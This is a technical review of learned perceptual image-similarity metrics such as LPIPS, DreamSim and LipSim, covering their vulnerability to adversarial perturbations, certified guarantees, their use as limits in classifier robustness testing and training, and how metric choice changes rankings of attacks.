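DreamSim was the most consistent, so Zhao and Simoncelli chose it for their main results. Its two errors were small (0.103 against 0.094 for a flower texture and 0.118 against 0.115 for glitter). Both involved imitations from the new method, which may just have been very good. DISTS was built to tolerate resampled texture, but it did worse than one might expect. Its training kept the distance between two crops of a texture small, but that does not guarantee that an imitation gets a larger distance.

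LPIPS may fail here because it compares features at matching positions. Two random crops do not line up, so their average squared difference is roughly the sum of their variances. If a real crop has a variance of 1 and an imitation with less contrast has a variance of 0.8, this difference is about 2 between two real crops and 1.8 between a real crop and the imitation. LPIPS can therefore rate an imitation that varies too little as closer to a real crop than another real crop is. Zhao and Simoncelli did not test this explanation.

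They also did not ask people to compare the images, and assumed that two real crops look more alike than a real crop and an imitation. This is reasonable for a poor imitation but less certain for a good one. The averages are a poor guide to single pairs. For a rug texture, DreamSim gave two real crops an average distance of 0.119 and the closest imitations 0.121, but the standard deviation between pairs of real crops was 0.037, so the order for any one pair would be close to random.

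### Adversarial changes to the metric's input

Because a learned metric contains a neural network, an attacker can optimize a perturbation against it. Ghildyal and Liu (2023) did this in *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics*, using the 12,227 BAPPS triplets on which all five raters had agreed. They perturbed whichever of the two distorted images the metric scored as closer to the reference, and counted the attack as successful if the metric then scored the other image as closer.

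One attack took up to 30 small steps along the gradient and could change each pixel value by at most about 4/255, the standard L∞ budget for ImageNet. Another changed a single pixel and needed only the metric's output, not its weights. The flip rates below cover only the triplets on which the metric agreed with people before the attack. The last column is calculated from the counts that Ghildyal and Liu report. WaDIQaM is an earlier deep quality metric.

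| Metric | Agreed with people before (%) | Flipped by gradient attack (%) | Flipped by one pixel (%) | Still agreed after gradient attack (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| L2 | 80 | 24 | 43 | 61 |
| SSIM | 81 | 54 | 18 | 38 |
| WaDIQaM | 83 | 100 | 31 | 0 |
| LPIPS with AlexNet | 92 | 78 | 82 | 20 |
| LPIPS with VGG | 90 | 88 | 66 | 11 |
| DISTS | 91 | 21 | 67 | 72 |

LPIPS agreed with human judgments much more often than L2 before the attack, but much less often than L2 after it. DISTS resisted the gradient attack better than any other metric in the table, but changing a single pixel still flipped two thirds of its correct choices.

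Some flips have causes other than learned features. A perturbation can change an L2 distance by at most the perturbation's own length, so the L2 flips must come from triplets whose two distances were already close. The flip rate therefore depends on both how sensitive a metric is and how narrow its margins are.

Ghildyal and Liu judged the visibility of the perturbations by eye and did not run a new experiment with human observers. The gradient perturbations were probably small enough to be hard to see. It is less clear that the single-pixel changes were. In one example, the root-mean-square difference over a 64 × 64 image was 1.38 on the scale from 0 to 255, which means the pixel changed by about 88 in each colour channel if all three changed equally. A dot like that can disappear in a busy texture but would probably stand out against a clear sky.

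Larger images were harder to attack. On 256 × 256 images from another dataset, the gradient attack flipped 73% of the correct choices made by LPIPS, 6% of those made by L2 and 4% of those made by DISTS. Tolerance to shifts gives only partial protection against a deliberate attack. The attack flipped 48% of the shift-tolerant LPIPS's correct choices on these images. On 64 × 64 versions of them, it flipped 82%, compared with 85% for ordinary LPIPS.

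#### Do the changes transfer between metrics?

Ghildyal and Liu also tested whether changes optimized against one metric fool others. They attacked LPIPS with an AlexNet backbone, using tiny spatial warps, and kept 2,726 successful examples in which they could not see the change. They then gave these images to other metrics, and repeated the test after adding 20 steps of the gradient attack on LPIPS:

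| Target metric | Flipped by warps (%) | Flipped by warps and gradient steps (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| L2 | 4 | 12 |
| SSIM | 4 | 26 |
| WaDIQaM | 3 | 11 |
| LPIPS with VGG | 6 | 43 |
| DISTS | 6 | 33 |
| PIM | 31 | 39 |
| Shift-tolerant LPIPS with AlexNet | 4 | 13 |

The changes transfer only partly from one metric to another. PIM handled uniform shifts best but was the most vulnerable of these metrics to the warps, which move different parts of the image in different directions. WaDIQaM looks robust in this table, but the direct attack flipped nearly all of its choices. A metric can therefore look robust in a transfer test simply because the attack was designed against a different metric.

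Checking a perturbation with a second metric is still useful, since most changes that fooled LPIPS did not fool the other metrics. But agreement between two metrics is weaker evidence when an optimizer has targeted one of them, especially if both use similar backbones.

#### Distances that are too large or too small

These attacks make the metric give too large a distance for a faint change. In a robustness test with a perceptual budget, this error would exclude perturbations that people can hardly see. If the tester instead reports the smallest distance at which a perturbation fools the network, the error would make the network look more robust than it is.

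A metric can also make the reverse error and assign too small a distance to a visible change, which lets an attack exceed its intended budget. Croce and colleagues started from a plain grey image and changed it to make its CLIP embedding as similar as possible to that of a photograph. This produced noise that looked nothing like the photograph when they used the ordinary CLIP model, but a recognizable version of it when they used an adversarially trained one. Ghildyal and Liu also reversed their own attack, making the metric rate the more distant of two images as closer.

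### R-LPIPS and the strength of the attack

R-LPIPS applies adversarial training to LPIPS. At each step, Ghazanfari and colleagues searched for the small perturbation of one distorted patch that most increased the error in predicting human choices, then adjusted the metric to reduce that error. They describe the resulting features as adversarially trained, but in their formula, training adjusts only the channel weights and the small network that turns distances into predicted choices. If the backbone stayed fixed, training could reduce the influence of fragile features but not replace them with better ones.

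Averaged over the six BAPPS test sets, LPIPS agreed with people 69.8% of the time on clean images and 59.9% when an attack changed one distorted patch by up to 8/255. R-LPIPS scored 69.2% on clean images and 62.4% under attack. Its lower clean score came almost entirely from ordinary edits such as noise and blur, on which LPIPS scored 74.6% and R-LPIPS 70.9%. On colourized pictures, R-LPIPS did slightly worse than LPIPS under attack.

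These attacked scores are suspiciously high. Random guessing scores 50%, and a strong attack should push the score well below that by making the metric choose the wrong patch. Ghildyal and Liu's attack flipped most of LPIPS's correct choices, so a score of 59.9% suggests that Ghazanfari and colleagues used a weak attack.

They also maximized LPIPS directly, allowing changes of up to 0.05 in each value. Nearly all the ImageNet-100 images they tested then had an LPIPS above 0.5, their threshold for a visible difference. R-LPIPS gave the same images much smaller distances, and its distances stayed fairly small even when the attack targeted R-LPIPS.

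This shows that the perturbations inflated LPIPS far more than R-LPIPS, but not that R-LPIPS gave the right values. The changes may also have been visible. On a scale from 0 to 1, 0.05 is about 13/255, and people in Laidlaw and colleagues' study often noticed perturbations of only 8/255.

### LipSim and robust CLIP under a stronger attack

LipSim limits how fast the metric's output can change. Its feature extractor f is 1-Lipschitz, which means that the embedding never moves farther than the image does in L2:

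‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖ ≤ ‖δ‖

Each layer satisfies this rule, so the whole network does too. The network was trained to reproduce DreamSim's embeddings on ImageNet photographs, its embeddings were scaled to length 1, and it was tuned on NIGHTS. The tuning rewards a margin, or gap, between the distances to the two candidate images. Requiring a larger margin should make the choice harder to flip, but can reduce accuracy on clean images.

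The robust CLIP metrics of Croce and colleagues rely on adversarial training of the whole image encoder rather than on such a built-in limit. The training uses either FARE or TeCoA, which trains the encoder to match perturbed photographs to their class names.

Croce and colleagues ran a 100-step attack on the reference image, which affects both distances. The table gives the percentage of correct choices on clean images, under an L∞ attack of size 4/255, and under an L2 attack of size 3. The robust CLIP models here use ConvNeXt, a convolutional network.

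| Metric | NIGHTS, clean | NIGHTS, L∞ attack | NIGHTS, L2 attack | BAPPS, clean | BAPPS, L∞ attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DreamSim | 96.2 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 73.1 | 0.0 |
| R-LPIPS | 71.6 | 16.2 | 26.9 | 72.8 | 7.0 |
| LipSim, margin 0.2 | 88.5 | 23.1 | 46.6 | 74.0 | 5.8 |
| LipSim, margin 0.5 | 85.1 | 32.8 | 53.1 | 73.1 | 7.0 |
| CLIP with FARE | 90.6 | 74.3 | 66.1 | 74.0 | 19.0 |
| CLIP with FARE, tuned on NIGHTS | 95.3 | 85.6 | 81.6 | 74.9 | 30.2 |
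| CLIP with TeCoA, tuned on NIGHTS | 95.0 | 87.2 | 84.5 | 74.7 | 29.2 |

DreamSim agrees almost perfectly with people, but loses that agreement under attack. Robust CLIP keeps most of its accuracy on NIGHTS under attack, and after tuning it scores about one point below DreamSim on clean images. LipSim loses more accuracy on clean images, 8 to 11 points, and is still easier to attack than Robust CLIP.

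When BAPPS is attacked, even the best metric makes the right choice only 30% of the time, well below guessing. The distorted patches in BAPPS often differ in subtle ways, so a small perturbation can easily reverse a metric's ranking of them. This matters for robustness tests, which often have to compare subtle changes.

These scores under attack are only upper bounds, so Croce and colleagues checked whether their attack was too weak. Running it for more steps did not lower the scores much, a different attack that used no gradients was no more effective, and large enough perturbations reduced accuracy to zero. These checks make the scores more credible, but a stronger attack could still lower them.

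Robustness also has drawbacks that the triplets do not measure. The robust CLIP models are less accurate than ordinary CLIP at classifying clean images. Croce and colleagues also used the metrics to detect sexually explicit images by finding the most similar image in a labelled collection. On explicit images, the FARE model was right 92.2% of the time without an attack and 75.0% under an L∞ attack of 8/255, compared with 95.6% and 5.4% for DreamSim. Tuning the FARE model on NIGHTS improved its agreement with that dataset's similarity judgments but lowered its clean accuracy on this task to 85.0%.

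### What a certificate guarantees

LipSim can guarantee some of its choices against every perturbation up to a certain L2 size, including those that no attack has found. The proof is short. Let x be the reference, and let x₀ and x₁ be the two candidate images. LipSim's distance is 1 minus the cosine between embeddings. Since all embeddings have length 1, the difference between the two distances is:

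M = d(x, x₁) − d(x, x₀) = f(x) · (f(x₀) − f(x₁))

If M is positive, the metric prefers x₀. Adding δ to the reference moves f(x) by at most ‖δ‖, so M changes by at most ‖δ‖ × ‖f(x₀) − f(x₁)‖. The choice therefore cannot flip as long as ‖δ‖ is smaller than:

R = M / ‖f(x₀) − f(x₁)‖

If the distances to the two candidates are 0.1 and 0.3, and the candidates' embeddings are 0.6 apart, then R is 0.2/0.6, or about 0.33. In that case, no change to the reference with an L2 norm below 0.33 can reverse the metric's choice of the closer candidate. The certified score at a given radius is the share of triplets on which the metric agrees with people and R is at least that radius.

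The formula also limits what LipSim can certify. R is the component of f(x) along one direction, and f(x) has length 1, so R cannot exceed 1. For a 224 × 224 colour image with values from 0 to 1, an L2 size of 1 corresponds to a typical change of only about 0.7/255 per value. The L2 attack in the table above has size 3, so LipSim's score of 53.1% under that attack is an experimental result that the certificate cannot guarantee.

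The certificate guarantees that the metric's choice is stable, but not that it is right. If LipSim picks the image that people reject, a large margin certifies the wrong answer. LipSim's clean accuracy on NIGHTS is 85% to 89%, so this can happen on more than a tenth of the triplets. In the extreme case, a metric that gives every image the same embedding satisfies the Lipschitz rule perfectly, but all its distances are zero, so it cannot tell images apart.

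The human choices included in a certified score were all made on the clean images. The score is calculated as if people would choose the same way after any perturbation within the radius. This assumption is plausible for changes as small as those LipSim can certify, but the mathematical proof does not cover it.

The Lipschitz rule can even force a metric to understate a visible change. For embeddings of length 1, 1 minus the cosine equals half the squared distance between them, so:

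d(x, x + δ) ≤ ½‖δ‖²

If one pixel on a plain background becomes brighter by 0.2 in all three colours (51 levels on the 0–255 scale), the change has an L2 size of about 0.35. LipSim's distance therefore cannot exceed 0.06, even if the dot is easy to see. The certificate also covers only changes that are small in pixel distance, so it leaves out harmless ones such as a one-pixel shift of fine stripes.

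## Measuring the robustness of whole networks

Testers use learned metrics in two ways. They can set a limit before the test, such as an LPIPS of at most 0.5, search for the most damaging image within it, and report the network's accuracy on the images found. They can also run an attack under a different limit, usually a pixel distance, and then report the LPIPS distance between the resulting images and the originals.

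Errors in the metric are more serious in the first case, because the search favors images that the metric scores wrongly. In the second case, they mainly distort comparisons between attacks.

### LPIPS as a limit

Laidlaw and colleagues wanted a limit that covers every perturbation people cannot see, whether it changes pixel values, colours or shapes. They used LPIPS to set it and called the result the neural perceptual threat model. For a classifier f and an image x with correct label y, an adversarial example is any image x′ that satisfies:

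f(x′) ≠ y and d(x, x′) ≤ ε

Here d is their unweighted, square-root form of LPIPS. To find such an image, they solve a constrained optimization problem:

maximize L(x′) = max over i ≠ y of [zᵢ(x′) − z_y(x′)], subject to d(x, x′) ≤ ε

The number zᵢ is the classifier's raw score for class i. If the correct class scores 5 and the best wrong class scores 3, L is −2. The attack succeeds once L rises above zero.

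With an L∞ limit, a search can simply clip every pixel value that has moved too far. LPIPS offers no such shortcut, because the set of allowed images has a complicated shape. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore developed two search methods:

- Perceptual projected gradient descent (PPGD) repeatedly takes a small step that increases L, and pulls the image back whenever it crosses the limit. One way to pull it back is to blend it with the original until the distance equals ε. Another is Newton's method, which uses the gradient of the distance to find a nearby image within the limit.
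- The Lagrangian perceptual attack (LPA) replaces the limit with a penalty and maximizes L(x′) − λ max(0, d(x, x′) − ε). The penalty is zero inside the limit and grows with the excess distance outside it. The weight λ starts at 0.01, and the search multiplies it by ten and tries again if the image ends up outside. After five rounds, it pulls back any image that is still too far away.

### Perceptual adversarial training

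Laidlaw and colleagues then used these attacks to train more robust classifiers. For each training photograph, a faster version of LPA searches for a nearby image that causes a large error, and the training adjusts the network to label that image correctly. The goal is to minimize the largest error within the LPIPS limit, averaged over all photographs. The faster attack skips the final step of pulling the image back within the limit, so some training images exceed it.

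They tested ResNet-50 classifiers on ImageNet-100 with five kinds of perturbation, none of which they had used in perceptual training. In this table, "all five" is the percentage of images that a network labelled correctly under every attack:

| Training | Clean | L∞ | L2 | JPEG | Warps | Colour | All five |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 89.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.4 | 0.0 |
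| L∞ | 81.7 | 55.7 | 3.7 | 10.8 | 4.6 | 37.5 | 0.5 |
| L2 | 75.3 | 46.1 | 41.0 | 56.6 | 22.8 | 31.2 | 12.3 |
| Perceptual, network's own features | 72.6 | 45.0 | 37.7 | 53.0 | 51.3 | 45.1 | 32.5 |
| Perceptual, AlexNet features | 75.7 | 46.8 | 41.0 | 55.9 | 39.0 | 40.8 | 25.5 |

The fairest comparison is between L2 training and perceptual training with AlexNet features, since the two networks are about equally accurate on clean images. They also do about equally well against L∞, L2 and JPEG perturbations. The combined score is 25.5% with perceptual training and 12.3% with L2 training, because the perceptually trained network does better against warps and colour shifts.

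Laidlaw and colleagues explain this by noting that perturbations from different attacks that were about equally visible had similar LPIPS distances but very different L2 and L∞ distances. A pixel limit that included warps and colour shifts would be so large that training would fail, while a moderate LPIPS limit can include them all.

Perceptual training also helped a little with random noise, blur, weather effects and digital artefacts. On average, these corruptions raised the error of the best perceptually trained network 37% as much as they raised AlexNet's, compared with 41% after L2 training.

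The advantage of perceptual training was less clear on CIFAR-10. Laidlaw and colleagues also trained a network there directly on all four kinds of perturbation in the test, using whichever did the most damage. It resisted all four on 21.4% of images, compared with 21.9% for perceptual training with the network's own features. Perceptual training took a quarter of the time and did not require knowing the test attacks in advance. With AlexNet features, perceptual training resisted all four on 27.8% of images, but its accuracy on clean images was 71.6%, compared with 84.0% for the network trained on all four attacks.

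The CIFAR-10 results also depended heavily on the training limit. When Laidlaw and colleagues lowered the limit for the network's own features from 0.5 to 0.4, the combined score dropped from 21.9% to 4.9%.

### Images that an LPIPS limit allows

Perceptual training can only prepare a network for images that the metric rates as close to the original. Ghazanfari and colleagues therefore attacked the perceptually trained CIFAR-10 networks under a different limit. They used the same two search methods but replaced LPIPS with R-LPIPS, their adversarially trained version, and kept the limit at 0.5. These are the accuracies in percent:

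| Features used in training | PPGD, LPIPS limit | PPGD, R-LPIPS limit | LPA, LPIPS limit | LPA, R-LPIPS limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Network's own | 13.1 | 3.1 | 2.1 | 0.0 |
| AlexNet | 26.6 | 4.3 | 9.8 | 0.2 |

Ghazanfari and colleagues conclude that stronger attacks can easily break perceptual training. But LPA had already broken most of it under the original limit, so only the PPGD scores could still fall by much.

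R-LPIPS also tends to give smaller distances than the other metric, so the same limit of 0.5 probably allows larger changes under R-LPIPS. Ghazanfari and colleagues describe the perturbations in their example images as invisible. A fairer test would set the two limits so that people notice the changes equally often.

Kettunen and colleagues had already shown that an LPIPS limit can allow very visible changes. They added slight noise to a photograph and used the LPIPS distance between the two versions as the limit. They then changed the original photograph to resemble a different one as closely as the limit allowed. Over 30 images, the altered photographs were about 16 times as far from the originals in L2 distance as the noisy copies were, and the examples look very different from the originals.

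E-LPIPS, an alternative to LPIPS, averages LPIPS over random shifts, flips, colour changes and rescalings of both images. Under a limit on E-LPIPS distance, the same attack produced images only three times as far from the originals as the noisy copies were.

An attack on a classifier has a different goal, so it may never produce such extreme images. In Laidlaw and colleagues' human study, people missed most of the changes that LPA made within a limit of 0.5.

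Perturbations outside the usual pixel limits were still a serious problem in late 2026, six years after perceptual training was introduced. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model*, attacked classifiers with an image generator that removes noise step by step. At each step, their program made small changes to the generator's internal representation and tracked their effect on the classifier's output probabilities. The attack did not limit the final pixel distance. With 720 queries per image, it lowered the average accuracy of eleven classifiers to 12.1%. Its strongest versions were also more effective than earlier attacks against four adversarially trained classifiers.

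### When the distance comes from the network under test

LPIPS can take its features from any image classifier, including the one under test. Laidlaw and colleagues call a test self-bounded if the classifier's own features define the limit, and externally bounded if another network's features do. They tried both on the same perceptually trained ImageNet-100 classifier. The AlexNet limit is twice as large because AlexNet distances tend to be about twice as large as those from ResNet-50. The table gives the classifier's accuracy in percent:

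| Search method | Own features, limit 0.25 | AlexNet features, limit 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PPGD, blending with the original | 43.3 | 45.2 |
| PPGD, Newton's method | 49.7 | 28.7 |
| LPA, blending with the original | 39.6 | 4.2 |
| LPA, Newton's method | 53.8 | 2.4 |

The most damaging attack left an accuracy of 39.6% in the self-bounded test and 2.4% in the externally bounded one. A tester who ran only PPGD with blending would have found almost no difference between the two tests and reported an accuracy of about 45% for a classifier that LPA almost completely defeats.

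Self-bounded tests are partly circular because a perturbation usually fools a classifier by changing its features, and the test counts that change as distance. If a faint pattern causes a disproportionately large change in the features, its distance is also large, and the limit excludes it.

Suppose two classifiers each rely on one feature and change their output when it moves by 0.5. In classifier A, the feature moves by 10 for each unit of pixel distance, and in classifier B it moves by 1. A fails at a pixel distance of 0.05 and B at 0.5, so B is ten times as robust by that measure. If distance is measured in each classifier's own feature, both fail at 0.5.

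The same thing happens in a large network. Let φ be the features used for the distance, and let h be the part of the network that turns them into class scores. If h changes by at most K for each unit of change in φ, then for every allowed image:

‖h(φ(x′)) − h(φ(x))‖ ≤ K‖φ(x′) − φ(x)‖ ≤ Kε

K depends only on the layers after φ. For ResNet-50, Laidlaw and colleagues take features from as late as the last convolutional stage, after which the network only averages over positions and applies one linear layer. The test therefore gives little information about how strongly the earlier layers respond to a perturbation.

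The bound is not exact for LPIPS because LPIPS ignores the lengths of feature vectors. A perturbation can change the class scores by making features stronger or weaker, without increasing the LPIPS distance. This may be one reason self-bounded attacks still succeed on many images.

Adjusting the limit for each classifier, as Laidlaw and colleagues did with limits of 0.25 and 0.5, helps correct for the difference in scale. But choosing each limit requires an outside standard, such as AlexNet distances. Laidlaw and colleagues used AlexNet for all their main tests, so that every classifier was tested against the same set of allowed images.

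An external metric can still favour a classifier trained with it. On CIFAR-10, one network trained with AlexNet features and a limit of 0.7 resisted all four standard perturbations on 16.7% of images, compared with 21.9% for the network trained with its own features. Under attacks with an AlexNet limit, the AlexNet-trained network did better, with 17.8% against 13.1% for PPGD and 4.9% against 2.1% for LPA. It also resisted L∞ and L2 perturbations better, which may explain part of this advantage. Testing with a metric not used in training would be safer.

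### LPIPS as a score for comparing attacks

Laidlaw and colleagues credit Matt Jordan and three co-authors with the first use of LPIPS to quantify adversarial distortion, in the 2019 paper *Quantifying perceptual distortion of adversarial examples*. A common score is useful for comparing attacks because their limits often can't be converted into one another. For example, a Wasserstein attack limits how much brightness has to move between pixels to turn the original image into the altered one, and this limit has no equivalent in L∞.

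In a study for the appliedAI Initiative, Bezirganyan tested whether LPIPS could measure L∞ and Wasserstein attacks on one scale. The study ran an L∞ attack on a VGG classifier and two Wasserstein attacks, with budgets that gave similar rates of misclassification. It also included control images, each with an equally visible perturbation taken from another photograph. If LPIPS measured only how visible a perturbation is, the adversarial examples and the controls should score about the same.

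With an AlexNet backbone, the gap between the two sets of scores was negligible for the L∞ attack but 0.157 and 0.513 for the Wasserstein attacks. With a SqueezeNet backbone, the Wasserstein gaps were 0.181 and 0.259. Bezirganyan concludes that these attacks fool both LPIPS and the classifier, even with a different backbone, and that comparing attacks still requires human surveys.

Bezirganyan acknowledges that the controls may not have been equally visible. A Wasserstein attack moves brightness within a photograph, so its perturbation probably follows that photograph's edges. The pattern would not line up with the edges of another photograph.

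Sample images from one of the Wasserstein attacks even suggest that LPIPS worked. Images with an LPIPS below 0.2 were almost indistinguishable from the originals, while those above 0.2 had very noticeable perturbations. The study gives good reason not to use LPIPS with a backbone similar to the attacked network, but its case against using it for Wasserstein attacks is weaker.

### Rankings that change with the metric

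Even when all attacks have the same pixel budget, the choice of metric can decide which one looks least visible. Vu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-I2V*, present a method for protecting photographs of people from misuse. It adds a perturbation that makes video generators produce distorted results from the photograph. They compared it with five other methods, all with a budget of 16/255:

| Method | SSIM (higher is closer) | LPIPS (lower is closer) | PSNR (higher is closer) |
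| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SDS (−) | 0.86 | 0.192 | 33.7 |
| VGMShield | 0.84 | 0.191 | 33.2 |
| AdvDM | 0.84 | 0.205 | 32.6 |
| SDS (+) | 0.84 | 0.206 | 32.5 |
| MIST | 0.82 | 0.271 | 31.4 |
| Anti-I2V | 0.80 | 0.200 | 32.2 |

Anti-I2V ranks last by SSIM, fifth by PSNR and third by LPIPS. Vu and colleagues argue that SSIM and PSNR are unfair measures of their method. It changes colour more than brightness, and they say people notice colour changes less, while SSIM and PSNR emphasize structure and pixel differences.

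This may be true, but LPIPS is not a reliable measure of colour similarity either, as its results on the colourized pictures in BAPPS showed. A human comparison of the protected photographs would be much better evidence.

LPIPS is also not an independent measure of the method, because Vu and colleagues included it in the objective that their program optimizes. As printed, the formula rewards a larger LPIPS distance, which would put the method at a disadvantage in this comparison. If the sign is a misprint, they judged the program partly on a score that it was reducing.

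### Comparing attacks at equal success

A comparison at equal budget also does not account for how well each method works. With one video generator, Anti-I2V lowered the similarity between the generated face and the real one to 0.448, compared with 0.554 for the next best method and 0.721 without protection. Its perturbations might be more visible because they are more effective. If so, a user could choose a smaller budget.

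Dai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization*, make this argument for transfer attacks, which use one network to create adversarial examples for others. At a budget of 16/255, PGD, a basic attack, scores as the least visible attack on most metrics but succeeds only 32% of the time. Stronger attacks can reach the same success rate with a smaller budget, and their images then score better than PGD's.

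Attacks can need very different budgets to reach the same success rate. To succeed about half the time, MI-FGSM needed a budget of 22/255, while a stronger attack, MDCSMEF, needed only 6/255. Dai and colleagues therefore recommend running each attack at many budgets and plotting its success rate against each metric. One attack is clearly better if its images have a smaller distance from the originals at every success rate.

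Two attacks with similar success rates can rank differently under different metrics, so matching success rates does not show which metric to trust. At a success rate of about 63%, the CAME attack had a slightly better LPIPS than TESSER (0.156 against 0.162) but a worse NIQE (6.40 against 5.32). Lower is better for both metrics. NIQE rates how natural an image looks without comparing it to an original.

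Laidlaw and colleagues instead compared each attack's success rate with how visible its changes were to people. People noticed 12% of the changes from an L2 attack that succeeded 59.0% of the time, and 9% of those from a PPGD attack that succeeded 68.6% of the time. This suggests that PPGD is stronger relative to its visibility. But each attack targeted a classifier trained to resist it, so the success rates also depend on how well each defence worked.

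### Reporting many metrics together

Dai and colleagues report nine measures of image quality for each attack. Besides PSNR, LPIPS, DISTS and NIQE, they include a multi-scale version of SSIM (MS-SSIM) and FID, which compares the feature statistics of two whole sets of images. These are some of the results at 16/255:

| Attack | Success (%) | PSNR (higher is better) | MS-SSIM (higher is better) | LPIPS (lower is better) | NIQE (lower is better) | FID (lower is better) |
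| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PGD | 32.0 | 28.6 | 0.953 | 0.155 | 8.29 | 40.9 |
| MI-FGSM | 42.9 | 26.9 | 0.923 | 0.289 | 13.08 | 59.9 |
| DIM | 57.1 | 26.9 | 0.912 | 0.296 | 10.34 | 76.4 |
| GRA | 74.7 | 26.6 | 0.902 | 0.262 | 7.88 | 97.5 |
| OPS | 96.1 | 26.2 | 0.879 | 0.293 | 6.75 | 143.2 |

OPS produces the most natural images by NIQE and the worst by MS-SSIM and FID. Someone who reported only one of these metrics could make OPS look like the best or the worst attack. Publishing all nine metrics prevents this and makes a consistent improvement more convincing. Dai and colleagues' own method, which discourages perturbations from using the full budget at many pixels, improved 62 of 63 scores across seven attacks and nine metrics.

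The nine scores are not independent evidence, however. FID takes its features from an Inception network, and Inception-V3 is also one of the classifiers that the attacks try to fool. Across the seven attacks, a higher success rate always comes with a higher FID, so FID may partly measure how well an attack disrupts classifiers, whether or not people can see the change. DISTS has a similar problem, because it uses VGG features and VGG-16 is another target.

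Percentage improvements are also hard to compare between metrics, because they depend on how each metric's formula is written. When Dai and colleagues applied their method to MI-FGSM, LPIPS fell by 31% and MS-SSIM rose from 0.923 to 0.953. That rise is a 3% increase in MS-SSIM, but it shrinks the gap to a perfect score of 1 by 39%, from 0.077 to 0.047. Similarly, taking the square root of the LPIPS values would turn the 31% improvement into 17%.

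Dai and colleagues also tuned the strength of their method for each attack to get the best image-quality scores on the same 1,000 images for which they report results, so the improvements would probably be somewhat smaller on new images. They do give the image size, pixel range and LPIPS backbone, which makes the scores easier to reproduce. They state that none of the metrics fully matches human perception and call studies with people the natural next step.

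Averages over a set of images can hide changes to individual pictures. Chen and colleagues measure image quality by FID, and report 59.6 for their basic attack and 72.0 for the strongest earlier method in their comparison. FID does not measure whether each adversarial image still matches its original. If an attack only swapped the photographs within the set, FID would be zero, even though most of the pictures would now show something else.

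Attacks that use image generators can add real features of another class. One version of Chen and colleagues' attack steers the generator towards the classifier's second choice, and they note that strong steering can introduce features of that class. Another version, which they developed to limit such changes, raised FID by at most 0.7. Testers could ask people to label the adversarial images to find out whether the remaining errors are real.

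## Measuring how artificial neurons respond to image changes

Testers usually judge an attack on a classifier by whether the label changes. The activation of a single unit can rise or fall by any amount, so they have to decide how much of a change matters and what to compare it with.

### Measurements on a single unit

Let a(x) be a unit's activation for the original image and a(x′) its activation for the perturbed one. In a convolutional network, testers often treat a whole channel as one unit and average its activations over all positions. They can then measure:

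- **Relative response change:** |a(x′) − a(x)| / |a(x)|.
- **Response curve:** the activation plotted against the image distance d(x, x′) as the perturbation grows.
- **Slope:** |a(x′) − a(x)| / d(x, x′), the response change per unit of image distance.
- **Largest distance at which the response holds:** the greatest d(x, x′) for which the activation stays within a chosen fraction of its original value.

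The relative change is misleading when the original activation is close to zero. A rise from 0.1 to 0.3 is a 200% change, but it hardly matters for a unit whose activation often reaches 20. Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations*, avoid this problem by dividing by σ, the standard deviation of the unit's activation over many ordinary photographs. They search for the largest response change within an L2 budget ε, average it over images, and divide by σ:

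s(ε) = average over x of [max |a(x + δ) − a(x)|, subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε] / σ

The measure for each artificial unit was the largest change in its response across 100 attacks with different random starts. Units just before the last layer of an ordinary ResNet50 changed by more than 10σ on average. Units in adversarially trained networks changed far less.

The slope depends heavily on the direction of the perturbation. For a small δ, the response change is about g · δ, where g is the gradient of the unit's activation with respect to the pixels, so only the part of δ that points along g has any effect. In an image with 150,528 values, a random perturbation typically changes the response about 1/√150,528, or 1/388, as much as the most effective perturbation of the same L2 size. The same unit can therefore look hundreds of times more sensitive in an adversarial test than in a test with random noise.

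*Suppress and Diversify* (2026), a paper on resistance to image corruption, uses the local Lipschitz constant, which is the largest slope in a neighbourhood of an image. Under noise and fog, the share of robust features in a ResNet18 fell steadily from the early layers to the later ones. Comparing layers this way requires a common scale for their activations, because multiplying a layer's activations by ten also multiplies its slopes by ten.

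### A worked example

Suppose two perturbations each lower a unit's activation from 8 to 6. Both have an L2 size of 3, but their LPIPS distances differ:

| | Perturbation A | Perturbation B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Relative response change | 25% | 25% |
| L2 distance | 3 | 3 |
| LPIPS distance | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| Slope per unit of L2 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Slope per unit of LPIPS | 40 | 6.7 |
| Slope per unit of √LPIPS | 8.9 | 3.7 |

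The unit is equally sensitive to both perturbations if their size is measured with L2, but six times more sensitive to A if it is measured with LPIPS. If LPIPS accurately reflects how different the images look, A is the more worrying result, because a much less visible change had the same effect on the unit.

But the unit's response was the same in both cases, so the factor of six comes entirely from the metric. If people found the two changes equally visible, the ratio would only reflect an error in the LPIPS score of at least one of them. Taking the square root of LPIPS also reduces the factor to about 2.4.

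The average slope also depends on how it is calculated. The mean of the two LPIPS slopes is 23.3, but dividing the total response change by the total distance gives 4/0.35, or 11.4. The mean of the slopes gives more weight to images with very small distances, where an error in the metric affects the slope most.

For such a ratio to mean anything, a tester has to report:

- the unit's layer, its original activation and its usual spread, and whether the measurement comes before or after the step that sets negative activations to zero;
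- how the perturbations were chosen, and whether an optimizer targeted the unit, the metric or both;
- the exact version of the metric, including its backbone, weights, input size and any square root;
- the response changes and distances themselves, as well as their ratio;
- whether the metric shares features with the tested network, which can hide a fragile response.

Showing people a sample of the perturbed images would also help. Croce and colleagues note that adversarial perturbations can fool LPIPS and DreamSim too, so a pattern optimized against a unit might also distort the distance in the denominator.

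### The nearest and farthest images with the same response

Many different images lie at the same distance from the original, and a unit may respond differently to each, which a curve with one response per distance doesn't show. Wang and Ponce (2022), in *On the Level Sets and Invariance of Neural Tuning Landscapes*, therefore looked for the range of distances at which a unit gives a particular response. They studied 360 units from six layers of an adversarially trained ResNet50.

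For each unit, they used an image generator to find an image that strongly activated it. They then chose a lower activation level, c, and searched for images that produced it while minimizing:

|a(x′) − c| + β × LPIPS(x, x′)

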